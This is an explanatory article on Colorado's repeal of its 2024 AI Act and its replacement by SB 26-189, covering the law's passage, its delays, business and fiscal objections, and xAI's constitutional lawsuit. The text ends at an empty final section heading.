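# Colorado's replacement of its 2024 AI Act with SB 26-189

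## What was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and why was it delayed?

On May 14, 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 Act), which repeals the state's 2024 artificial intelligence law and replaces it with a narrower one. The earlier law, Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 Act, or Colorado AI Act), never took effect. The 2026 Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and applies to decisions made on or after that date.

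Both laws concern software that organizations use when they decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or a public benefit. Suppose a landlord in Denver has one vacant apartment and sixty applications. She pays a screening company to run software that reads each applicant's credit file, rental history and court records and returns a score between 0 and 100. She opens only the ten files with the highest scores. One applicant scores 41 because the software matched him to the eviction of another man with the same name. He receives a two-line rejection and does not know that a score exists, so he has no reason to ask for a correction. The landlord does not know about the mistake either. The scoring may also cause harm that is visible only across many applicants. If the formula marks down income from disability benefits, disabled applicants will be among the unread files more often than others, even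 though neither the screening company nor the landlord intended it.

The case is hypothetical, but The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that consumer advocates already saw AI-based discrimination in background checks, résumé screening and car insurance premiums.

Most of the 2024 Act's terms for the parties and decisions involved carry over into the 2026 Act. The screening company is a *developer*, a business that makes, sells or substantially modifies the tool. The landlord is a *deployer*, a business or body that uses the tool in decisions about people. Choosing a tenant is a *consequential decision*. JD Supra's *Colorado's First of its Kind Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* defines this term in the 2024 Act as a decision with a significant effect on whether someone obtains education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance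 or legal services. The list in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps all of these except legal services.

Both laws can apply even when the landlord picks the tenant herself. The 2024 Act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. The 2026 Act covers *automated decision-making technology* (ADMT), which processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. It regulates ADMT only where the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. A score that determines which ten files the landlord opens would very likely meet that test.

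The central concept of the 2024 Act was *algorithmic discrimination*. Under the definition in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), it occurred whenever using an AI system led to "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that put people at a disadvantage because of a protected trait, such as age, race, disability, sex or religion. "Treatment" covers a tool that treats people differently because of the trait. "Impact" covers a tool that applies one rule to everyone but leaves a protected group worse off, as with the disability income in the landlord's formula. The other applicant's mistaken eviction is not algorithmic discrimination unless such errors fall more heavily on a protected group. The parts of the 2024 Act useful to him would have been the rights to correct data and to appeal.

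The 2024 Act was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have had to use reasonable care to guard against known or foreseeable risks of such discrimination. The main measures would have been documenting their systems, running risk-management programs, completing impact assessments (written reviews of a system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards), telling people when a system figured in a decision about them, letting them correct their data and appeal, and reporting discrimination to the attorney general. Only the attorney general could have enforced these duties.

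### The first comprehensive state AI law

Law firms and reporters called the 2024 Act the first comprehensive AI law in the United States because it applied across many sectors. It still left most uses of AI alone. Foley & Lardner's *Colorado Passes New AI Law to Protect Consumer Interactions* (2024) contrasted it with the AI laws of Utah and Florida, which set out no general duties for high-risk systems. Consumer Reports described the bill as the first in the nation to protect consumers from high-risk AI across a wide range of circumstances.

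Colorado already had a narrower law governing how insurers use outside consumer data, algorithms and predictive models, and the 2024 Act treated insurers subject to that law as compliant. The Act would have put a single set of duties on employers, lenders, landlords, schools, hospitals and public agencies that use high-risk systems, and it would also have bound the companies that build them. Any business offering an AI system meant to interact with consumers would have had to tell them that they were dealing with AI, even if the system was not high-risk.

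Polis more cautiously described the bill as among the first in the country to attempt to regulate the industry on such a scale. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) is also cautious, saying that the law "was billed as" the first of its kind.

### Passage in the spring of 2024

Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat and the state Senate majority leader, sponsored the bill. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication traces the legislation to a bipartisan group of about 30 state lawmakers that the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organization, had brought together to work on AI. As part of that work, Rodriguez paired up with James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator. According to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, the two men worked on identical bills that other states or Congress could use as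 a framework.

Accounts differ on how much industry contributed to the text. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, told The Colorado Sun that the bill originated in model legislation by a human resources technology company. Workday, a company in that business, replied that it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. Both accounts could be true, since Rodriguez acknowledged that Connecticut's bill had influenced his own.

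Rodriguez introduced the bill on April 10, 2024, four weeks before the session ended. The Colorado General Assembly records show how much of the work fell in the last days:

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| April 24 | Senate Judiciary Committee advances the bill | 3–2 |
| May 3 | Senate passes the bill; House introduces it the same day | 23–11 |
| May 8 | House passes an amended version | 41–22 |
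| May 8 | Senate accepts the House changes and passes the bill again | 28–7 |
| May 17 | Governor signs | |

The bill spent five days in the House, where about half a dozen Democrats joined most Republicans in voting no. One Democrat and six Republicans opposed it in the final Senate vote.

Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont said he would veto Maroney's bill, and it failed while Colorado was still voting. Rodriguez then had to choose between withdrawing his own bill and making Colorado the only state with such a law. Members of the Polis administration, among others, urged him to settle for a task force. He went ahead with the bill, telling the Senate that he had narrowed it from a much broader range of technologies to high-risk discrimination. Unlike the governor's office, the attorney general's office testified that the bill might contain too few guardrails. Two years later, at the signing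 of the replacement, Rodriguez told CBS News (2026) that the 2024 law had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps "a little bit ahead of my time."

### The governor's signing statement

Some people at the Capitol expected a veto. Polis, a Democrat who had founded internet companies before entering politics, signed the bill on May 17 but told lawmakers in an attached letter that he did so "with reservations." He considered the guardrails, the limits on the bill's scope and the long lead time enough for him to sign. In the rest of the letter, he mostly asked the legislature to change the bill.

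His most specific objection was to the definition of algorithmic discrimination. He wrote that anti-discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, but that this bill departed from that practice by "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent." Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024) printed extracts in which he encouraged lawmakers to reexamine the concept before the law took effect and asked them to consider the effect of a separate anti-discrimination framework for AI alone.

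Polis was right that the bill reached unintended effects, but he overstated the contrast with existing law. The bill's definition covered only *unlawful* treatment or impact, which presupposes that other laws already prohibit some effects regardless of intent. The 2024 Act clearly added a duty to look for such effects in advance and guard against them, and most of its paperwork came from that duty.

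In the letter, Polis also warned of a "complex compliance regime" for developers and deployers and of a patchwork of state rules that could hamper innovation and deter competition. He preferred a federal law. Failing that, as JD Supra quotes him, he wanted the General Assembly to work with stakeholders on a bill to amend the act in line with evidence-based findings. He also wanted industry leaders and others to use the time before 2026 to "fine tune" the provisions.

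Because the law would not take effect until February 1, 2026, Rodriguez could keep it and Polis could sign it despite not wanting it in force as written. Supporters also wanted changes. Scherer called the enforcement provisions very weak and the exemptions for small businesses and trade secrets too generous, though he thought the bill was as good as he could have hoped for. In the same session, lawmakers enlarged an existing AI task force from 15 to 17 members and widened its remit to include bias.

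Less than a month later, on June 13, 2024, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser formally committed to revising the law in an open letter to technology companies and the public. About 200 business leaders had written to the governor about the law, Colorado Politics (2024) reported. The legislature would not meet again until January 2025, and The Colorado Sun (2024) called a special session before then highly unlikely.

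### Failure in the 2025 session

Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the 2024 Act in the House, introduced the amending bill, SB 25-318, on April 28, 2025, with the session almost over. In one of its main changes, some requirements would have applied only where an AI system made a consequential decision or was the "principal basis" for it, according to the Colorado General Assembly summary. This could have decided whether those requirements applied to the landlord. A score that narrows sixty applicants to ten is plainly a substantial factor in the choice of tenant, but a landlord who then reads ten files and interviews three people could argue that the score was not the principal basis for her decision. The bill would also have widened the exemptions for smaller companies and delayed the attorney general's power to investigate and enforce until January 1, 2027.

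Consumer advocates, industry groups and lawmakers could not agree on the package, so it did not advance. With hours left in the session, Polis and others asked the legislature to postpone the 2024 Act instead. Several Democrats tried to attach a delay to another bill, SB 25-322, but Titone stopped them with a filibuster. The session ended with the law unchanged and its duties due to begin in less than nine months.

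### The August special session

In early August 2025, Polis called a special session, mainly to close a budget gap caused by that summer's federal tax and spending law. He also put the AI law on the agenda. The session opened on August 21, and members filed four bills to amend the 2024 Act.

As introduced, Rodriguez's bill, SB25B-004, would have replaced the 2024 provisions with rules for "algorithmic decision systems," according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary. A person who received an adverse decision could have asked for a list of up to 20 personal characteristics that had most influenced it. Developers and deployers would have shared joint and several liability, so a claimant could have recovered an entire loss from either one. Consumer and labor groups backed the bill, while business associations objected above all to the liability rule. A rival House bill, supported by technology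 and business groups, would have reduced the compliance duties and made clear that only the attorney general could sue.

Both plans failed within the week. LexBlog attributes this to lawmakers, civil society advocates and a "fractured" technology and business lobby failing to agree on final compromise language. Businesses were therefore not united against the law. A liability clause puts companies that build AI tools at odds with companies that use them, because each has an interest in the other paying when a decision goes wrong.

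Lawmakers cut SB25B-004 down to a change of date before passing it. The signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) replaces February 1, 2026 with June 30, 2026 wherever the old date appeared. Its only other edit swaps "promulgated" for "adopted" in two places. Every duty in the 2024 Act stayed the same. The bill kept a title about increasing "transparency for algorithmic systems," though it no longer contained any new rules on that subject. According to the timeline in Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025), the Senate passed the bill on August 25, the House passed it on August 26, and Polis signed it on August 28.

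The five extra months gave the legislature another chance to revise the law in a regular session, which would run from January 14, 2026 to early May, several weeks before the new deadline. Polis convened a working group in fall 2025, and its recommendations contributed to the 2026 Act.

The 2024 Act did not come into operation on June 30, 2026 either. By then a federal court order had blocked enforcement, Weiser had said he would not enforce the law that summer, and Polis had signed the replacement. Morrison Foerster (2026) therefore concluded that the 2024 Act "will not take effect." But apart from some rulemaking and administrative provisions, the 2026 Act, including its repeal of the old text, takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the 2024 duties remained in Colorado's statutes for the second half of 2026, past their start date but unenforced.

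## Why did businesses and the governor want the 2024 Act changed?

Colorado General Assembly lobbying records show that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, the Colorado Technology Association and the Colorado Hospital Association registered as seeking amendments to the 2024 bill rather than as opponents. The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce registered against the bill, and Consumer Reports registered in support. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a labor federation, opposed the bill on April 12 but was only monitoring it by May 6. After the signing, Workday congratulated Polis on "a critical first step," according to Pluribus News' *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill*.

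The August 2025 special session also drew heavy lobbying. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* quotes an Axios Denver analysis of state records, which found that more than 100 companies and organizations had hired roughly 150 lobbyists to work on Rodriguez's replacement bill. Bzdek (2025), in *The big winner of the special session*, said the tech industry hired all 150, although he also named health care companies among the clients. The number of lobbyists is a poor guide to how much their clients spent.

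Some top state officials agreed with much of the business case. When Polis called the special session, he cited "widespread agreement that changes need to be made," according to Axios' *Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session* (2025). Attorney General Phil Weiser had already asked lawmakers for more time. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), he warned of unintended consequences and of "a competitive disadvantage in an emerging field."

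### Compliance costs for small firms

Much of the 2024 Act's paperwork would have been due every year. A deployer would have had to complete an impact assessment at least annually, and again within 90 days of a substantial change to the tool. In *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce called it "unnecessarily burdensome" to assess a tool that had not materially changed, or to assess any tool more than once a year. They also wanted developers to be able to reuse documents written for another jurisdiction's law.

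TechFreedom (2025), a technology policy group, published a coalition letter warning that employers would face documentation, notice and appeal requirements "even for routine tools." The signers expected uncertainty about the law's definitions to raise costs, particularly for small and mid-sized businesses. Vanessa Rutledge of the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank in Denver, told Complete Colorado (2025) that the law would "bury small developers and startups in red tape."

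The Act did let small deployers that met certain conditions skip the risk-management program and the impact assessment. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado's AI Task Force Warns of Compliance Challenges* puts the threshold at fewer than 50 employees. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought this too generous, while Polis called the exceptions narrow. Each had a point, because the exception covered only deployers. The landlord with one vacant apartment would probably have qualified, but a six-person startup that sold her the screening software would still have had to give her the full set of documents.

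Advocates replied that the people affected by these decisions are harmed too. TechEquity (2025) wrote to lawmakers about seniors who feared that insurers were using algorithms to deny necessary care and giving doctors less than two seconds to review a decision. It asked the legislature to strengthen the Act.

### The job forecasts

The best-known forecast of economic harm from the Act, in *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), was a loss of roughly 40,000 jobs and more than $4 billion in state GDP in 2030. The report was written for the Common Sense Institute, which describes itself as nonpartisan and as "a leading voice for free enterprise."

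To produce the forecast, the researchers assumed that the Act would raise production costs by 1% in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services, and entered that figure into REMI, a commercial model of regional economies. They chose 1% partly because they had little data and partly to show that even a small burden could do damage. The forecast is therefore an estimate of what a 1% cost increase might do to Colorado, not evidence that the Act would have caused one. One percent of everything a hospital or bank spends is also a large sum for a law that covered only some of its software.

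Young and colleagues got a far smaller result when they looked at a specific compliance cost. They assumed employers' spending on human resources technology would rise by 5% to 10%, or $49.7 million to $99.4 million statewide. They estimated that the larger increase would leave Colorado with 1,290 fewer jobs in 2026.

Their forecast for technology companies has even weaker support. Research on the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, found that the average venture capital deal raised 39.6% less money after the law took effect. Young and colleagues first applied this drop to Colorado's venture investment and forecast 764 fewer jobs in 2030. They then applied a cut of about 40% to the whole technology sector's contribution to economic growth and forecast 30,359 fewer jobs. However, smaller venture deals do not imply an equal fall in the sector's growth. The researchers also left out most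 effects on consumers, so the forecasts cannot show whether the Act's costs would have outweighed its benefits.

Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, scaled the work up to the whole country and estimated losses of up to 713,000 jobs. That figure depends on a 1% decline in productivity, which they presented as the institute's projection for Colorado. Young and colleagues had taken the 1% from a Florida study, which had also assumed it. Crenshaw and Richards also cited survey results in which 65% of small businesses were concerned about the costs of conflicting AI laws, and a third said they would scale down their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like Colorado's and California's. They gave no sample size. The answers are evidence that owners were worried, but they do not show what compliance would have cost.

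### Costs to government, schools and hospitals

In August 2025 the mayors of Denver, Aurora and Colorado Springs asked lawmakers to amend or delay the Act. In their letter, quoted in Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* (2025), they warned of "new and complex burdens" on schools, hospitals and employers and put the cost of implementation at over $5 million. The Colorado Hospital Association and the Colorado Association of School Executives later supported the replacement at its Senate committee hearing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026).

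Officials disagreed about how much the 2024 Act would cost the state. Colorado Legislative Council Staff, the legislature's nonpartisan analysts, concluded in its *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) that the Act required no appropriation because agencies could request money later if they needed it. The Judicial Department disagreed and estimated $673,957 for the first year, mostly for probation services. A year later it expected at least $1.4 million, Denver7 reported. For the state as a whole, the budget director estimated $2.5 million to $5 million a year and Polis estimated up to $6 million, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*.

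Much of the difference came from how many computer systems each official thought the law covered. The state's Office of Information Technology assumed it would review every statewide system and estimated that it would need $5.4 million and 33 full-time positions a year. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1009* (2025) recorded that estimate but did not adopt it. By then, lawmakers had funded half a position, for the probation division, which had asked for seven.

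Rodriguez's bill, the alternative that consumer and labor groups supported in August 2025, would also have been expensive. Analysts expected the bill as introduced to cost the state at least $7.1 million a year, according to the fiscal note reproduced by Plural Policy. For the 2026 Act, Colorado Legislative Council Staff (2026) estimated a cost of $56,286 in the first year and nothing in the second. Fiscal notes count changes from existing law, so the full cost to agencies of complying could be higher.

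### Vague terms

Business groups said they could not tell what the Act covered. In joint proposals, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber called "unlawful differential treatment or impact," the central phrase in the Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, "potentially vague." They wanted to replace it with a violation of existing state or federal anti-discrimination law. They also wanted to limit "housing" to buying or renting a primary residence, and employment decisions to those that significantly affect hiring, promotion, termination or pay.

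Some of these edits would have clarified the law, while others would mainly have narrowed it. At least one, which would have added "other internal business operations tools" to the list of exempted technologies, was itself vague.

The best evidence for the complaint is that the state's own agencies disagreed about what the Act covered. The Judicial Department assumed that it covered any work done within an electronic system rather than by a human. The legislature's analysts read it more narrowly, because most state systems simply applied legal rules that people had programmed into them. In 2025 the analysts acknowledged that agencies still differed over which systems would trigger the requirements, so a small company without a legal department had good reason to be unsure too.

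Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that Colorado's civil rights protections already applied to algorithms and that lawmakers should close any loopholes sector by sector. Consumer and labor groups disagreed that existing law was enough but were willing to simplify the Act. The American Civil Liberties Union praised Rodriguez's 2025 bill as a "streamlined framework" that would cut red tape, Colorado Politics reported. Pluribus News' *Consumer, labor groups back plan to replace Colorado AI law* described the bill as significantly scaling back the 2024 Act.

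### Developers and their customers' decisions

The three business groups complained that the Act "expects Developers to anticipate or predict uses" of their systems, and asked lawmakers to limit developers' duties to known risks. A company that sells a tenant-screening tool, for example, may not know whether a landlord treats its score as one factor among many or rejects everyone who scores below 60.

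The complaint was partly right. A developer's duty of care covered reasonably foreseeable risks, even ones the developer did not know about. But those risks had to arise from the "intended and contracted uses" of the system, so the screening company would not have had to guard against a customer who used its tenant scores to hire staff. Developers also had to describe to customers the reasonably foreseeable uses of their systems. A violation could have brought a civil penalty of up to $20,000.

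Businesses objected more strongly to the joint liability in Rodriguez's 2025 bill. In the *Colorado Chamber Statement on AI Legislation* (2025), Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, said the changes that some groups wanted would have made Colorado "the only state in the country" with such a liability system. She was referring to that bill, not the 2024 Act. As introduced, the bill let developers avoid joint liability if they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent misuse or could not have foreseen it.

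Supporters of developer liability reasoned that the company that builds a tool can find its faults more easily than the landlord who buys it. Representative Brianna Titone said in January 2026 that she and other lawmakers wanted to shift more of the burden from the companies that use these products to the developers, according to Denver7's *Departure of Colorado's largest public company, Palantir, could mean economic pain*. Oduro blamed the collapse of the August talks on industry pressure over developers' responsibilities (*In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power*, 2025). She is policy manager at Data & Society, a research institute that supported Rodriguez's bill.

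### Companies leaving Colorado

Dan Caruso, an investor who cofounded the telecom company Zayo, compared the Act to a state in the 1990s deciding "We're scared of the internet" and pushing the jobs elsewhere, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State*. In April 2026, Caruso and more than 230 other business and technology leaders published an open letter, which Polis endorsed, under the name Ensuring Colorado's Innovation Future. Axios' *Colorado leaders warn of a "deteriorating" business climate* (2026) reported that they listed AI rules among several threats to growth, alongside labor and environmental regulation.

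The same month, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2026) publicized a count of 98 relocations or lost opportunities since 2019, of which 27 were in 2025. The Colorado Sun checked some of the cases and found reasons unrelated to AI regulation:

| Company | What happened | Reason found |
|---|---|---|
| Leprino Foods | Moved production from a California plant to Texas | Aging plant and high costs in California |
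| Meyer Burger | Dropped a planned solar cell plant in Colorado Springs | A key customer went bankrupt |
| Techstars | Moved its headquarters to New York in 2024 | Access to funding, talent and markets |

Techstars, a startup investor that Polis cofounded, has since begun restarting its Boulder program. Other entries in the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *2025 Relocations Tracker* cite mergers, and one cites development regulations. A Chamber executive told Rocky Mountain Voice that the problem was not tied to any one law.

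Palantir, a data analytics company and then Colorado's largest public company, moved its headquarters to Miami in February 2026, too late to be included in the count. *Colorado Regulatory Climate Draws Scrutiny After Palantir Relocates Headquarters to Florida* (Rutledge, 2026) attributed the move to the Act because Palantir had mentioned the law in its annual report. Public companies routinely use those reports to list laws that could affect their business, so the mention suggests that Palantir saw the Act as relevant but does not establish that it left because of the Act.

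The Chamber's own surveys suggest broader discontent with regulation. *A Survey of 169 Members of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce* (McFerron, 2025) found that 71% considered Colorado's business climate more costly or burdensome than other states'. The members were interviewed in November and December 2024, and all belonged to an organization that campaigns for lighter regulation. In the Chamber's *2025 Colorado Business Leaders Survey*, 41% named labor and employment requirements as the most burdensome regulations, 32% named environmental rules, and 8% named data and customer privacy. Together with licensing and minimum wage laws, these categories made up 92% of first choices, so few respondents could have named AI regulation.

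The published evidence does not identify a company that left Colorado because of the 2024 Act. The Act could still have affected investment, because a relocation count does not include a founder who starts a company in Texas instead, and investors can react to a law before it takes effect.

### Differing state laws

Polis's worry about a patchwork of state laws was also a central complaint of business groups. In *AI policy is too important for Colorado to get wrong* (2025), J.J. Ament, who leads the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, and his co-author Davia called each new state law "one more hoop for innovators to jump through." Crenshaw and Richards argued that a company operating nationwide must in effect follow the strictest state's rules. The American Innovators Network, whose partners include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator, supported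 a temporary pause on state AI regulation. It said in *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation* that the pause would give startups a chance to "not only succeed but thrive."

When state laws differ, a screening company that sells in 30 states may need separate notices and documents for each. States can reduce that work by adopting similar laws, which Rodriguez and Maroney had tried to achieve with their identical bills. Workday also hoped other states would align with Colorado.

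According to Oduro, business and technology groups have also warned that a federal bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, would stifle innovation. Congress had not set a national standard. Young and colleagues counted over 150 AI bills in the Congress that ended in January 2025, none of which passed.

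## What did xAI's lawsuit argue, and where does it stand?

On April 9, 2026, xAI, which develops the Grok language model, sued Attorney General Phil Weiser in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado. It asked the court to declare the 2024 Act unconstitutional and to stop Weiser from enforcing it against the company. The Act was then due to take effect in less than twelve weeks, and no lawmaker had introduced a bill that session to amend it. No judge has ruled on any of xAI's claims.

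xAI is a Nevada company with headquarters in California and no offices in Colorado. HR Dive describes it as a SpaceX subsidiary. To bring the case, it had to show that the Act would apply to it, even though Grok is a general-purpose model rather than a hiring or lending tool. According to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Grok qualified as a high-risk system because customers can use it to screen résumés, process mortgage documents and help review medical images. That argument is weaker for the public chatbot, because xAI's consumer terms forbid high-stakes automated decisions and the Act's duty of care covered only a system's intended and contracted uses. The terms for business customers contain no express ban.

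xAI challenged only the rules for developers. It said that it was not a deployer, so the duties of employers, lenders and landlords were not at issue.

On April 24 the U.S. Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 entitles the federal government to join an equal protection case that the U.S. attorney general certifies is of general public importance. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) calls this the first federal move to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order. The department's own complaint alleged only equal protection violations, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

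Weiser's office declined to comment on the suit, and Colorado has never filed a defense because the court suspended the deadlines before he had to answer. The best replies to xAI come from the Act's text, Supreme Court decisions and a similar case in California. xAI quoted Polis's signing letter and Weiser's remark that the law was "really problematic," but both men were criticizing the policy and did not concede that it was unconstitutional.

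### Free speech

xAI's first claim attacked the duty to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Developers make choices when they select training data, reward some answers over others and write the standing instructions that a model receives with each question. xAI argued that these choices are expression, like those of a video game designer or a social media company arranging users' feeds. It had designed Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking," and said it would have to retrain or restrict the model to comply. In its view, Colorado would then be changing xAI's message and denying users Grok's unaltered answers.

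The company also argued that the duty depended on the content of speech, because it applied when Grok helped assess a job application but not when Grok wrote computer code. The Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded the use of a system solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." xAI called this exclusion viewpoint discrimination. A law that favors one viewpoint normally faces strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. xAI said Colorado could not show this, because other civil rights laws already prohibited intentional discrimination.

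Colorado could have replied that the Act regulated decisions about people rather than ideas. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court wrote that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without being a law about speech. By the same reasoning, a state can regulate a tenant score even though the score conveys information. The reply is less convincing for a general-purpose model like Grok, because retraining it to summarize résumés more fairly could also change its answers about history or politics.

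The second claim concerned disclosure rules, which would have required developers to give customers documents about a system's risks, training data and bias testing, and to publish a summary on their websites. Developers would also have had to notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused or probably caused algorithmic discrimination. xAI argued that the First Amendment protects companies from being forced to state facts, not only opinions. Courts are more lenient about required disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, but xAI said these were neither, because experts disagree about how to define and measure bias. It suggested that Colorado test the models itself and publish the results.

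xAI had made a similar argument against a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, called that law "modest on its face." A court refused to block it and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The ruling would have helped Colorado defend its own training-data summaries. It would have helped less with the statements about discrimination risks, which require more judgment than a description of data. xAI also pointed out that AI companies already publish bias evaluations. It meant this as proof that the law was unnecessary, but it also suggests that developers could have complied.

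### Effects outside Colorado

Two claims relied on the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states and which courts also read as a limit on state laws. The Act protected any Colorado resident, and xAI argued that it applied even when residents were in other states. For example, a Coloradan might visit a health care company's office in another state, where staff use Grok in a medical decision. xAI argued that it could then be liable under Colorado law, even though the software, the company and the decision were all outside Colorado.

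The Supreme Court has given states considerable freedom to pass laws that affect businesses in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The passage of *Ross* that xAI relied on concerns businesses with no connection to the regulating state, but xAI acknowledged that Grok had many registered users in Colorado. The traveling patient is a harder case for the state, but a court could rule that the Act doesn't apply to such cases without striking down the rest.

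A court can strike down even a law that applies only within the state if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. xAI said it would have to change Grok nationwide, at a significant cost it did not estimate, to prevent a harm it called "highly speculative" because the legislature had made no findings about it. Elsewhere in the complaint, xAI cited three discrimination lawsuits over algorithms, including one about tenant screening, to show that experts and courts were still debating AI bias. The allegations in those lawsuits are not proof, but they make the harm harder to dismiss as speculation.

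xAI also described existing law in two ways. Under the Commerce Clause, it said that federal statutes and their Colorado counterparts already prohibited "discriminatory outcomes" in the same fields. In its speech claim, it faulted the Act for reaching beyond intentional discrimination. Plaintiffs may argue inconsistently, but the first statement weakens the second, along with Polis's similar objection to the Act.

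### Vagueness

The Due Process Clause requires a law to give fair notice of what it prohibits. xAI listed terms that it said failed this test, including "algorithmic discrimination," "substantial factor" and "credible report." It asked how far back "historical discrimination" goes and whether one consumer's complaint would count as a credible report. Because the attorney general could write the rules and alone could enforce them, xAI feared that he could choose his targets arbitrarily.

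One of xAI's examples was a judge who uses AI to make a spreadsheet of clerkship applicants' schools and grades. xAI said the Act would treat this as a substantial factor in hiring, but it quoted only the broader half of the definition. The other half required the factor to be capable of altering the outcome, and the Act separately excluded systems intended for a narrow procedural task. Courts also routinely apply the "reasonable care" standard in negligence cases.

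The disagreement among Colorado's own agencies about which systems the Act covered would have been better evidence for xAI. But xAI had told the court that Grok was a high-risk system, so it could not easily complain that it was unable to tell whether the Act covered Grok.

### Equal protection

xAI's last claim returned to the diversity exemption. The company argued that a developer could treat people differently by race and still comply, provided that its aim was diversity. Courts apply strict scrutiny to racial classifications, and Colorado had identified no specific past discrimination that would justify one.

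The exemption was narrower than xAI suggested. It covered expanding a pool of applicants, as a landlord does when she advertises a vacancy in more neighborhoods. It did not cover choosing among people already in the pool, such as by adding ten points to the scores of applicants of a particular race.

In a press release, the Justice Department also objected to the duty to prevent unintentional effects on protected groups. It reasoned that companies, fearing liability, would monitor results, find differences between groups and adjust their systems until the differences disappeared. The department wrote that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance," in a passage reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

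This objection is more serious, because matching group results may be the cheapest way for a company to protect itself. But the Act required companies to take reasonable care against *unlawful* effects, not to produce equal results. Companies can also reduce some disparities without considering anyone's race. For example, if mistaken eviction records affect one group more than others, a screening company can match names and birth dates more carefully for everyone.

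### The order of April 27

On the day the Justice Department joined the case, all three parties asked the court to suspend it. According to StateScoop, Weiser said in the motion that he did not intend to write rules until the legislative session ended. He also did not intend to enforce the 2024 Act "or any legislation replacing or amending" it until the rulemaking was over.

Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a revised version of the motion three days later. The *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) is best described as an agreed stay that binds the attorney general. It is not a temporary restraining order, which a judge issues to prevent immediate harm after considering factors such as whether the plaintiff is likely to win. Chung found that a stay would avoid litigation costs and serve the public interest, but he did not consider whether the Act was constitutional.

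The judge barred Weiser from starting to enforce, or even investigate, alleged violations of the 2024 Act or any law enacted that session to replace or amend it. The order covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. xAI must file that request within 28 days after the final adoption of rules, along with an amended complaint if it needs one.

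Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) presents the order alongside Weiser's earlier undertaking. The order gives businesses more, because it is binding and lasts until after the injunction ruling, whereas Weiser had stated an intention that would expire with the rulemaking. It also covers every company, although xAI had asked for protection only for itself. The order defines the protected violations by when they occur, so they remain protected after the period ends. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) likewise reported that violations in this period "will be protected from penalties and investigation."

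The order did not suspend the 2024 Act itself or change its start date. It also did not restrict enforcement of other laws, so Colorado could still pursue a landlord or employer under its ordinary anti-discrimination statutes.

### The case after the repeal

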